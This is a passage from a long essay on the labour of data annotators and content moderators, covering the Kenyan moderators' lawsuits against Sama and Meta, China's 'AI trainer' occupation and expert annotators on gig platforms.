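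Recent studies suggest that expertise matters for some ratings and hardly at all for others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and trained experts rated the same conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Crowdworkers may have credited people's good intentions, while the experts judged what those people said. If the experts' theories of empathy are right, rating empathy seems to be something people have to learn.

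In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people rating a health chatbot found accuracy hard to judge but were more confident about clarity and relevance. They still marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that AI judges tended to overlook. One of those judges was GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the human raters' advantage may have shrunk or disappeared.

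*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts on a question's exact topic with experts in a nearby area. The two groups gave similar results when they checked the precision of citations, but they rated relevance differently. When an AI judge disagreed with them and explained why, both groups kept their own answer about equally often, but the less specialised experts were more likely to defer to the AI, while the specialists more often accepted its answer as one reasonable view among several. Part of the specialists' skill may be knowing when a question has more than one good answer.

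Clients already accept that some ratings require expertise, and *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labels cost up to $500 an hour. Clients have much less information for judging the skill required by tasks that fall between labelling a traffic light and labelling a tumour.

### What clients can see

Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, studied how clients judge the people who do their tasks. They collected interviews with 52 Americans who had commissioned data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, 38 for research and 14 for commercial products. Students on a graduate course conducted most of the interviews between November 2022 and January 2023 and found participants partly through their own contacts, so the sample is not representative, but the accounts are detailed.

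Most of these clients knew almost nothing about the workers, whom they described as the general public, "random" or strangers. They worried a lot about "bad actors". They praised good data but never called an individual worker good. Eleven set pay by estimating how long a task took and applying their local minimum wage, and another eleven picked an amount that felt appropriate or was random. Only five varied pay by the type of task.

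Because the platforms reveal so little, clients judge skill by what Rothschild and colleagues call proxies. One client wanted workers with an approval rating above 95 percent, and another required 99. The minimum number of past tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. One team rejected answers that arrived much faster than its own members' had in trials. An annotator who draws boxes all day will be faster than a client who has drawn a few for practice, so this test can reject her work because she is skilled.

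Other clients rejected answers that differed from the majority. In the Tigray case, this could exclude the only person who understood an insult. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, workers who risk losing their pay suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess what the client wants. The client then receives the expected answer and never learns what the workers knew.

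Some clients paid for skill when they could see its results. One calculated that paying significantly more for "Master" workers, a designation Amazon gives to people with a strong record, was cheaper because their answers were so much better. Others doubted that the designation meant much. Cedefop, the European Union's vocational training agency, says the problems of platform work include skills that don't transfer between platforms and credentials that lack validity. Without a credential that clients trust, a good worker has to prove herself again to each new client, often without pay.

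Published research leaves out much of the same information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported whether annotators had training for only 18.7 percent of the tasks, and their language proficiency for 24 percent. Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than studies that built datasets. The annotators may well have been trained and fluent even where the papers didn't report it.

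### Do the labels cause any of this?

None of these studies tests whether calling data workers invisible, dirty or an underclass makes people overlook their skill. The clients whom Rothschild and colleagues describe could have overlooked it without reading such labels, because the platforms gave them few ways to see it. One client did choose a word based on the type of contract, using "employee" only for the company's full-time annotators, not for platform workers. No other client used the word.

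Bennett and colleagues offer the most support for the idea that descriptions of data work affect the work itself. In 2021 they held two 90-minute online workshops with eight AI practitioners. One participant asked whether the researchers meant "low-level implementation" or "high-level stakeholders". Even Amie, a participant who knew how hard potholes could be to label, said she would ask underwriters to label insurance risks but send field boundaries to "the gig economy". The researchers argue that such descriptions influence how engineers design tasks, and that the results then reinforce those descriptions. An engineer who thinks a task is simple might write sparse instructions, get poor labels back and conclude that the annotators are unskilled.

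The loop is plausible, but its terms came from practitioners, not sympathetic journalists. "Low-level" implies the work is easy, while "invisible" might prompt an engineer to look more closely. The workshops also produced explanations that don't depend on wording. One participant observed that people who earn 20 or 25 cents per label have good reason to hurry. Underwriters need specialist training, so preferring them isn't necessarily snobbery.

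Several annotators at the Indian firms had flattering titles such as "data annotation engineer", and job advertisements presented the work as a reputable part of the AI boom. Managers still raised daily targets as soon as annotators met them, and some firms preferred cheaper beginners. This suggests that a firm's costs can matter more than what it calls its workers, though it doesn't prove that unflattering labels are harmless.

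An experiment could separate the effect of the label from that of the contract by varying both. Clients would all see the same annotator's record, some with the label and some without. Half of each group would be told that she was an employee, and the rest that she was a contractor paid by the task. Every client would then rate her skill and suggest a fair hourly wage. If the label lowered the suggested wage by 50 cents and contractor status lowered it by three dollars, campaigners would know to fight contractor status first.

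Clients might suggest a generous wage when they don't have to pay it, so the researchers should also have them set real pay for a real task. Many might offer the minimum wage whatever they had read, in which case the label could lower their opinion of the worker without affecting her pay. Legislators and ordinary readers would need separate tests, because "underclass" might make them think she deserved more. Reading a label once also can't reproduce the effect of years of headlines. A platform could run a longer trial by describing the same workers differently to different clients for several months and recording pay and rejections, as long as it guaranteed the workers' earnings during the trial.

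## Have the labels changed pay, law or union standing?

Without such a trial, the closest thing to a test is a place where journalists exposed harmful data work and the workers then tried to gain something from the attention. In Kenya, moderators have been in court since 2022. A judge can do little about a complaint that people overlook a worker or look down on her, because the court needs to know what duty someone owed her and broke. The moderators' lawyers therefore had to describe them in more definite terms, as exploited, injured, employed and, briefly, skilled.

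### Time's reports on Sama

On 14 February 2022 Time published "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", about the people who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi. It reported low pay and trauma, and described how Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, lost his job after trying to organise his colleagues. "Sweatshop" is also a label of hardship, but it describes a workplace rather than the workers. Sama replied two days later with a statement, "What TIME got wrong", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists in its timeline of the case.

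Time soon reported that Sama was raising its Facebook moderators' pay. Time's earlier article probably prompted the rise. If so, exposure under a harsh headline helped to raise wages within weeks, without Sama first having to think more highly of the moderators' skill.

The rise didn't make the job well paid. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a moderator she calls Wabe, who had taught university science in Ethiopia before he joined Sama. He said he earned less than two dollars an hour and had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each post. In January 2022 he opened a video of a massacre in his own country and recognised friends among the dead, but his supervisor refused him a five-minute break.

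Time's second investigation, in January 2023, covered Sama's work for ChatGPT. Pidoux and colleagues also cite Fairwork, which documented "a broader culture of fear" at the company. Sama's managers discussed Fairwork's findings with it and said they were committed to better conditions. That promise was a limited gain, and the complaints and lawsuits continued.

### Motaung's petition

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, three months after the first article. Foxglove, a British organisation that supported him, presented the case as a way to make Facebook put moderators' health before money. Motaung went to court mainly as someone the two companies had wronged. His petition, on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators, alleged poor working conditions, unfair labour practices and breaches of fifteen articles of the Kenyan constitution.

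One of Motaung's arguments came closer to a claim for credit. According to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2023), which reports the country's court decisions, he said that his work was "directly related to the survival and improvement" of Facebook. This is roughly Huws's point that data workers are at the centre of production, but Motaung used it to explain why Meta belonged in the case and didn't ask the judge to decide how difficult the work was.

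Meta asked the labour court to remove it from the case because it was a foreign company that didn't trade in Kenya. In February 2023 the judge refused and gave Motaung a chance to serve the papers on Meta properly.

### Sama leaves content moderation

By then Sama was leaving content moderation. It gave its Facebook moderators notice of redundancy on 10 January 2023 and stopped moderating at the end of March. Meta handed the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel.

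Forty-three moderators filed a new petition in March, and more than 130 others joined them. They called the redundancies a sham and said the companies were punishing them for Motaung's lawsuit. A Reuters report in The EastAfrican (2024) gives a slightly different version, in which they said they had lost their jobs for organising a union. They also said Majorel had blacklisted them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the suit alleges that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

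In their petition, the moderators asked the court to declare that the companies had underpaid them, cancel their confidentiality agreements, give them their jobs back and award compensation. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the total compensation sought at $1.6 billion, while Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* puts it at 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $200 million.

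Wabe, one of the petitioners, told Hellerstein that moderators were "soldiers in disguise" and that "everybody is safe because of us", but that the moderators themselves were not. By comparing moderators to soldiers, he claimed credit for their work and acknowledged that it injured them. Courts have no such legal category, so the petition presented him as an employee.

### Skill in the courtroom

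Skill came up twice in the dispute over the redundancies and did not help the moderators much either time. The appeal judgment, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), describes both exchanges.

The moderators complained that the companies had ignored their seniority, skill, ability and reliability when deciding whom to dismiss. Sama answered that it was abolishing every moderator's position, so it had nobody to choose between. An employer may have to keep its best workers when it cuts some jobs, but not when it closes the whole department.

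Majorel told the court under oath that it knew what the job required and set its own hiring criteria, and that Sama's former moderators were not the only people in the region qualified to do such work. Pidoux and colleagues want employers to accept that moderation takes qualifications. Majorel accepted this, but as part of explaining why it didn't need to hire these particular moderators. Having their skill acknowledged gave them little protection because other people had it too.

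### The ruling of June 2023

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya granted the moderators a long list of orders that would last until the trial. He based them on his findings that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer, with Sama merely its agent, and that content moderation is "inherently hazardous" work.

He reached the first conclusion by looking at who controlled the work. In his view, the work belonged to Meta, which provided the digital workspace, set the policies, used software to supervise the moderators' performance, and based their pay on those measurements. Sama recruited and trained the moderators, provided office space, and handled personnel matters. The close monitoring that raises worries about surveillance was therefore also the best evidence that the moderators worked for Meta.

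Sama had said that Meta hired another contractor, which subcontracted the work to Sama, but nobody had identified this firm. This troubled the judge, who remarked on how complex employment becomes when some of the parties stay anonymous. A campaign against the invisibility of workers could learn from this, since the moderators needed the court to see the companies above them more than they needed to be visible themselves.

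The judge had weaker evidence for the hazard. It included a psychiatrist's letter about one moderator's insomnia. He also relied on Sama's own conduct. The firm had provided counsellors and offered a year of support to people who lost their jobs, and he took this as an admission that the work could harm them. That is reasonable, but it might discourage another employer from offering counselling.

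Most of the orders treated the moderators as employees or as people at risk. One called them qualified.

| What the judge ordered until the trial | The moderators' standing in that order |
|---|---|
| Meta and Sama must not carry out the redundancies, and contracts about to run out must continue | Employees |
| Meta must not give the same work to other moderators unless it keeps the existing ones on terms at least as good | Employees |
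| Meta and Majorel must not turn away "qualified content moderators" because they had worked through Sama | Qualified workers |
| Meta and Sama must provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care instead of "wellness counselling" | People whom the work has injured or may injure |
| The companies must sort out foreign moderators' immigration status and protect them from deportation | Migrant employees |
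| Five other parties to the case must review how the law protects health and safety in digital work | People exposed to a hazard |

The court came closest to professional recognition in its order about qualified moderators, but the order was meant to stop a blacklist. Majorel would still have been free to choose a better candidate from elsewhere.

At least one court ruling from this period concerned the moderators' pay. CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* reports that Sama stopped paying salaries after a court had barred it from laying people off, and that the court then ordered it to pay what it owed. The order covered the ordinary pay in the moderators' contracts, not a higher rate for skilled work. In August a judge sent both sides to mediation, which collapsed on 16 October 2023, when the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of ignoring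 their requests for compensation and mental health care.

### What survived the appeals

Kenya's Court of Appeal gave two judgments on 20 September 2024, one good for the moderators and the other bad.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), appeal judges allowed two cases against Meta to go ahead. Meta's lawyer had argued that the company had no real or virtual presence in Kenya and that Kenya's constitution couldn't bind it. Mercy Mutemi, for the moderators, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian decision that an American company did business in Australia because it had many online customers there. The judges left this dispute undecided because it depends on facts that a court can settle only after a full hearing.

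The moderators had won the right to a trial, which is valuable because Meta, a foreign company, says Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it. But they hadn't yet established that Meta employed them, which the appeal judges also listed among the questions for the trial.

In the other judgment, the same court criticised Justice Ongaya for deciding too much when he granted temporary orders. A judge at that stage has to ask whether the claimants have a serious case and might suffer harm that money can't repair. He had gone further and found that Meta was the employer and that the work had made people ill, based on written evidence untested by cross-examination. According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the judges set aside his orders on working conditions.

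They objected to the timing, which doesn't mean they thought the work was harmless. Sama's lawyer had told them, however, that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia, and that weakness could be serious at trial. The moderators have filed more evidence in the labour court. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* describes material on post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression among the 185 claimants, 140 of whom had been examined. The word "traumatised" in a headline could have helped to find a lawyer or a doctor, but it proves nothing about a particular moderator, so the examinations are much stronger evidence for a claim of injury.

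The temporary orders were meant to protect one group of moderators, but they may also have led to another group losing their jobs. Majorel had already hired and trained moderators when the court stopped it from using them, and its lawyer said the firm had to dismiss more than 200 staff in December 2023 as a result. Majorel had an interest in stressing this, but the first group's lawyers would have to face the problem anyway, because a client can't give the same contract to everybody.

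Meta next signalled it would go to the Supreme Court. Justice Mathews Nduma refused to suspend the moderators' case in the meantime. He was due to rule on both petitions on 12 February 2026, but Capital FM (2026) reports that he postponed the rulings. Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, said the continued delay added to the psychological harm the job had done him. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed.

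Others have since gone to court or to the press in much the same terms. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports on another suit against Meta and Sama, in which a worker under a code name accuses the companies of intimidation and of getting rid of people who don't comply. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are also seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Workers still usually complain of exploitation and trauma, which could be because these terms are effective or only because lawyers tend to copy earlier cases.

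### A union without registration

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and announced the African Content Moderators Union, with the support of the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. The new union wants recognition for its members' expertise as well as better conditions, and this was a more open appeal to skill than any other step in Kenya.

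The union has gained a public voice but is still unregistered, so it can't make an employer bargain, which is a union's main purpose. The Turkers who campaigned against mass rejections had a similar problem, since Amazon listened to them but still decided for itself what to do.

The union faced simpler obstacles than press coverage of an "underclass", which might have kept officials from imagining these workers as a profession. A union needs members in jobs, and many of its founders had lost theirs. James Oyange's dismissal from Majorel coincided with his advocacy. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo lost their jobs at Sama at the same time, when their project went to Majorel and their contracts were close to ending. All three see a pattern of retaliation. The evidence for it is stronger in Oyange's case, because Sama was cutting every moderator's job when Malgwi and Kgomo lost theirs, including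 the jobs of people who had not spoken out.

Another court decision could prove more useful than registration. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court has confirmed outsourced workers' right to join trade unions and to benefit from the collective agreements at their workplace. COTU is Kenya's central trade union organisation. If the ruling covers moderators, they could join a registered union instead of waiting for their own to be registered. They would have this right as outsourced workers, whether or not anyone considered them skilled. The ruling would do less for annotators on microwork platforms, because they have no employer to be outsourced from.

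### The government takes a side

Kenyan politicians noticed data workers. On 9 December 2024 the president announced in a public address that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to a petition by 35 technology workers that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises. The petitioners, who included moderators and ride-hailing workers, asked a court to stop parliament from considering the bill. They said the Senate had never held the public hearings it owed them, and that parliament's majority leader had confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments from Kenya unless the bill passed.

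Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers have objected to three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, saying all three favour foreign investors over local workers. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect sided with Meta.

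This case is evidence against the idea that visibility brings protection. The government knew about the moderators' lawsuit and responded by offering protection to the firm they were suing. Ministers may sincerely have thought, like defenders of impact sourcing, that a poor job was better than none.

Stressing the moderators' skill could weaken the companies' threat to leave in a way that stressing their suffering can't. The threat is frightening only if the companies can easily find the same labour elsewhere, so a minister who believed that experienced Nairobi moderators were hard to replace would have less reason to give in. But the belief would have to be true, or Meta would at least have to share it, and Majorel's statement about other qualified people in the region suggests that the companies don't.

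### Did exposure cause any of this?

Time exposed Sama, Motaung sued, Sama withdrew, and the moderators lost their jobs. The dates are partly consistent with each event having led to the next. Motaung filed within three months of the first article, and the publicity plausibly helped him find money and allies. But his grievance predated the article, which was largely about him.

Sama's withdrawal is harder to explain. By January 2023 the company had faced a damaging article, a lawsuit and attempts to organise its staff, and it may also have been losing money or running out of patience. The moderators blamed the lawsuit or the organising, not the press. Time's second report can't have prompted the decision, since it came out on 18 January, eight days after the first redundancy notice.

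Oyange says he lost his job at Majorel for speaking out, though neither of Time's two investigations was about that firm. One rough comparison is weak evidence, but it does count against treating press exposure of their employers as the source of the moderators' insecurity.

The effect of the labels themselves is even harder to isolate. Every article that used a label also reported facts about wages, clients or violent videos, and the lawyers used those facts. Neither of the two appeal judgments depends on whether moderators are invisible, do dirty work or belong to an underclass. The labels may have mattered earlier, by persuading a donor to pay for a lawyer, or later, by putting off an employer who would never admit it. Neither effect would appear in a court record.

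An older case suggests that slow and modest results are normal. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers looked after chatrooms for the internet company AOL without pay, which was a kind of content moderation. Pidoux and colleagues recount that the volunteers protested and brought a class action over their unpaid work, and that AOL settled it in 2011 for $15 million. Shared among 20,000 people, that would be $750 each before legal costs.

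### When the client leaves

The worst outcome for the workers came in 2026, this time for annotators. In February, two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that people at Sama were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* says workers told the reporters about recordings of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March, according to the Kenyan news site HapaKenya (2026).

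On 16 April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended the contract. They got six days' notice. Less than two months had passed since the newspapers' report, according to a BBC calculation quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

Equidem, a labour rights group, concludes in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that Meta would rather cut ties with a contractor than correct the harm. In Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), the head of Sama's Kenyan business says that changes to clients' programmes are normal in the industry. Sama also said it had tried to keep the work.

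The timing makes it likely that exposure contributed to Meta's decision, though HapaKenya presents the link as speculation and a client may drop a supplier for several reasons at once. If exposure did lead to these people losing their jobs, it was because of what the footage showed, not how anyone described the workers. A reporter who called the annotators highly skilled image analysts would have embarrassed Meta just as much by reporting what was in the images.

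This is the strongest reason to be wary of exposure, and changing the labels doesn't remove it. The people who told users of the glasses something important about their privacy suffered for it, and other annotators will have concluded that talking to journalists is risky. But that doesn't mean silence is safer for workers in general, since many of the moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 had never spoken to anyone.

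The companies can also act much faster than the courts. Meta's exit took effect for Sama's annotators within a week of the notice, while Motaung's case has gone on for more than four years. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for accountability in technology, called for compensation for affected data workers, investigations into the companies, and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present model leaves workers to pursue claims against a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays out of the dispute.

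A client that leaves may also become harder to sue. Gathimba describes a separate case that Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal institute brought against Meta. Meareg's father was the Tigrayan professor murdered in 2021 after posts on Facebook. Kenya's High Court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed on 14 December 2022. Sama closed that operation three months later. If the petitioners had filed after the closure, they would have needed another reason for a Kenyan court to hear the case.

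## Does official or professional status improve the work?

Kenya's moderators are still asking employers and the state to treat their work as skilled. China did this for data labellers in February 2020, when it added "artificial intelligence trainer" to its national list of occupations and included labellers under it. If official status does as much good as Pidoux and colleagues hope, Chinese labellers should have better pay and conditions by now. So far, most of those who have clearly gained already had a degree in another field.

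### China's AI trainers

Chinese skill certificates run from level five, the lowest, to level one. Shanghai's AI industry association, 上海市人工智能行业协会, examines AI trainers at levels five, four and three. Candidates must be at least 16 and meet the entry conditions for their level. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026), 16,300 people took these assessments in the city in 2025, and nearly 11,000 received certificates.

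Anyone can label data without the certificate, so it provides little of the occupational closure that seems to raise wages elsewhere. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) explains that the labour ministry writes national standards to guide vocational courses, training and assessment. Those purposes don't include setting wages. China has also recognised 121 new occupations since 2019, so being on the list does little to distinguish AI trainers.

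Official tests don't make clear what an AI trainer does. Candidates for Guangdong province's certificate in data annotation draw boxes around pedestrians and number plates, trace the outlines of cells, and answer questions on probability and machine learning (广东省人力资源和社会保障厅, *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范*). An excellent labeller could pass that test but fail badly in Shenzhen's 2026 competition for AI trainers, where contestants have to write Python, train models to detect objects, and design AI agents (人工智能训练师职业技能竞赛执委会, *深圳市第十六届职工技术创新运动会暨2026年深圳技能大赛*, 2026).

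Many people who want the certificate don't seem to want a job in labelling. *人工智能训练师考证培训火爆 工会夜校坐满了学AI的职工* (李, 2026) reports on a visit to a trade union night class in Shanghai that filled up as soon as enrolment opened. Most of the students were between 25 and 50, had jobs, and came from outside computing. Their teacher, Wang Li, expects AI training to become part of jobs in hotels, media and manufacturing, and thinks it may not remain a separate occupation. She calls the certificate proof of study and says what counts is whether people can use the skills at work.

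### Who earns more

The most favourable report on pay concerns a scheme in Shanghai's Xuhui district that works with companies such as SenseTime to train AI trainers. By October 2026 it had certified 5,193 people and sent more than 1,600 workers to AI companies. 上海人力资源和社会保障's *用工显著缺口！徐汇人工智能训练师相关岗位平均薪资提升近50%* (2026), an article from the city's labour authorities, reports in its headline that average pay in related jobs has risen by nearly 50 percent.

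The article's main example is a chemical engineering graduate from Yunnan province, surnamed Lin, who had applied for jobs without success. After almost a month of training, she found work cleaning and sorting chemical data for 13,000 yuan (about $1,800) a month. That was 50 percent more than she had expected, but it doesn't show how her pay compared with that of a similar graduate without the certificate. The course plausibly helped her, but her employer needed someone who understood chemistry, which she couldn't have learned in a month.

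Yicai Global's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* reports that workers the scheme has placed earn a median of 150,000 to 200,000 yuan a year. Some certificate holders have gone into data analysis at chip companies instead of labelling. About 95 percent of the scheme's certificates are at level three, so the levels don't yet work as a career ladder.

Xuhui also plans to send basic image labelling to Yuanyang, a county it supports in Yunnan, where local people will label the images after a short course and return the data to Shanghai. This could bring welcome jobs to Yuanyang. It also means the scheme helps some people into better jobs in Shanghai while moving the simplest labelling to a poorer place.

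*AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (交汇点新闻, 2026), a report from Jiangsu province, describes Zhang Zhishuo, who still does the basic work of drawing three-dimensional boxes around cars and pedestrians in laser scans of roads. He earns between a few hundredths of a yuan and a little over a tenth of a yuan per box. He would rather call himself an "AI trainer" than a labeller or a "box drawer", so the official title matters to him, but it hasn't changed how his employer calculates his pay.

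Zhang's kind of work pays far less than the best-paid jobs. The figures below also come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China alleged exploitation of student interns in AI industry* and 韩's (2026) newspaper profile, *有大厂开出月薪4万元 AI训练师到底是干什么的？*.

| Work in China | Monthly pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational students labelling for one firm, reported in 2023 | 3,000 to 4,000, of which their schools took 600 to 1,000 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
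| Basic labelling, reported in 2026 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 交汇点新闻 |
| Average in job advertisements for labellers and AI trainers, 2025 | 6,479 | 韩 |
| "AI trainer" at Huawei in Hangzhou, advertised in 2026 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 韩 |
| Top of the range for specialist labelling, 2026 | 50,000 | 交汇点新闻 |

The first two rows come from different sources, so they can't establish a trend, but they don't show that official status has raised the basic wage. It may have stopped wages from falling. An official title could hardly have protected workers from large losses of work, though. One manager in Jiangsu estimates that software can now replace about 85 percent of human labelling in mature fields such as self-driving cars, and a labelling company in Xuzhou that once had more than a hundred staff now has just over twenty full-time employees.

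The higher figures may not be for labelling. The newspaper profile is about Lu Zongyue, an AI trainer in Hangzhou with a mathematics degree from the University of California, Irvine. His company makes software that recognises diseased bone-marrow cells. Hospital doctors label the cells, and Lu removes faulty samples, trains the model and tests it. He is good at his job and now runs a department, but his success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone who draws boxes.

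### Conditions behind the title

The most thorough research on Chinese labellers' conditions mostly predates the latest government measures. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) draws on fieldwork at 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024, with 192 interviews. The annotators were mainly middle-aged women, people with disabilities, and interns from vocational schools. Wu and colleagues found that the American government leaves annotation to companies, whereas the Chinese state treats data as a strategic advantage and helps run some of the places where people label it.

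*Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, a Sixth Tone essay from the same research, describes labelling centres in communities where the government had resettled mountain villagers. One community gave a technology company three years of free space and asked it to hire women with little schooling or with children to look after. When orders ran out, the centres sent workers to official training sessions that were really basic labelling drills, for a subsidy of 50 yuan a day. The subsidy helped workers through the slack period and kept them from quitting before the company needed them again. The essay describes the Chinese media's name for these women, "the teachers who train AI", as true in some sense but "too romantic".

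The jobs did have advantages. They were close to home, and managers knew when each worker had to collect a child from school. But these advantages came from local people knowing one another and from the community's bargaining with the company, and the women would have needed them just as much without a title.

The government has since put more effort into labellers' skills than into their terms of employment. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), issued by China's planning agency and three other bodies, calls for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2027. It proposes revising the occupational standards, certifying more workers, and making it easier for skill certificates and professional qualifications to count for each other. It also promises tax relief and protection for the "rights and interests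 of data labeling enterprises", but contains nothing on labellers' wages, hours or contracts. Other laws may cover these, but the ministries evidently didn't see better terms of employment as part of making labelling a skilled occupation.

A job title doesn't guarantee a say in the work either. *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (2024), a study of AI in Chinese newsrooms, includes interviews with three data annotators. After four years of official recognition, none of them had ever been to a formal meeting about the design of an AI tool or been asked how to improve the datasets they labelled. Three people can't represent the whole country.

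### Doctors, lawyers and doctoral students

Outside China, some annotators get their status from a university or a profession. AI companies want doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to write difficult questions for language models and judge the answers. Yang found that a few such tasks pay hundreds of Australian dollars an hour, but a doctorate doesn't guarantee anything close to that rate.

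AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, begins with John, who was about to start a doctorate in literature when he joined the platform Outlier in December 2024. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, paid him $15 an hour for 36 hours of work and nothing for 12 hours of training, so he actually earned $11.25 an hour. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, American data workers of all kinds reported a median of $15 an hour, so John's education did not earn him higher pay.

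John and an oncologist differ mostly in what other employers would pay for their time. Hospitals pay oncologists a lot, so AI companies have to compete with them. China Daily (2026) describes an AI trainer who brought clinical expertise to the job when she changed careers five years ago. Doctors who stop labelling can still call themselves doctors. Someone without a medical degree may have learned a great deal from five years of rating medical answers, but has no qualification to show for it.

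Vendors rely on outside credentials in more ordinary work too. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, the vendor generally looked for technical annotators with an engineering degree and coding experience. It sought a degree even for the "non-technical" group. 56 percent of the annotators were in India and 24 percent in Nigeria. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, argues that platforms keep their more valuable tasks for people with credentials or company connections, which leaves most women annotators in Latin America with badly paid, easily reassigned work. Mushro has ties to the annotation company Sapien AI and surveyed only 30 people, so her argument is plausible but not firmly established. She also reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can earn over three times as much as recordings from Latin America, a gap that skill can't explain,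 since Colombians speak Spanish as well as Spaniards do.

### Experts on gig contracts

High status in an earlier profession doesn't necessarily bring a better contract. Outlier calls its workers "contributors", and its terms don't promise them any work. A timer records their hours, and they have to pause it to go to the toilet. On some projects they earn nothing if they run out of time. One American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document, couldn't find the last error the system had flagged, and faced losing the pay for the whole task. John spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. Projects that do start can also end abruptly, as Ruth Fowler found on four platforms in 2026.

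Expert annotators are no closer to the client than other annotators are. In a published statement about the people who compare and test its models' answers, quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic describes the platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Experts therefore have the same difficulty as Sama's moderators in holding to account the company that uses their work.

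Workers brought three cases against Scale AI in California between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first, workers allege that Scale, Outlier and a staffing firm dismissed more than 500 people without the legally required 60 days' notice. In the second, a former contractor, Steve McKinney, says the company promised him $25 an hour, paid only part of it, and misclassified him as an independent contractor. The third concerns overtime and rest periods. These are allegations, but they closely match what workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch. They are also much like the complaints of people with far less education.

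Experts are better protected mainly because they can leave. John left Outlier and started his doctorate, but someone who depends on the platform to pay the rent has to wait for the next task. People with another income may make things worse for those without one, because they can afford to accept a low rate for a few hours a week.

It is unclear whether hiring expert annotators raises or lowers the standing of other data workers. A company that hires a lawyer to label legal answers acknowledges that labelling can require judgment, and moderators could use this to argue that their own work does too. But in China, the search for specialists has encouraged managers to describe ordinary labellers as people who can only click a mouse. If the industry adopts this view, hiring more doctors and other experts could make ordinary labelling look simpler.

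A Jiangsu industry official, Chen Jun, suggests training people for three tiers of work. Labellers in the lowest tier would follow set standards. People in the middle tier would need to know a field such as medicine or law. Those in the highest would write the labelling rules, control quality and plan datasets. Drawing boxes on images doesn't teach people medicine, so most labellers couldn't reach the middle tier through their work. Some could plausibly move straight to the highest tier, because writing good rules depends on knowing where the old rules failed, and labellers find this out every day. If data work becomes a profession, it will probably develop from these highest-tier jobs.

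### What "AI tutor" can do for an employer

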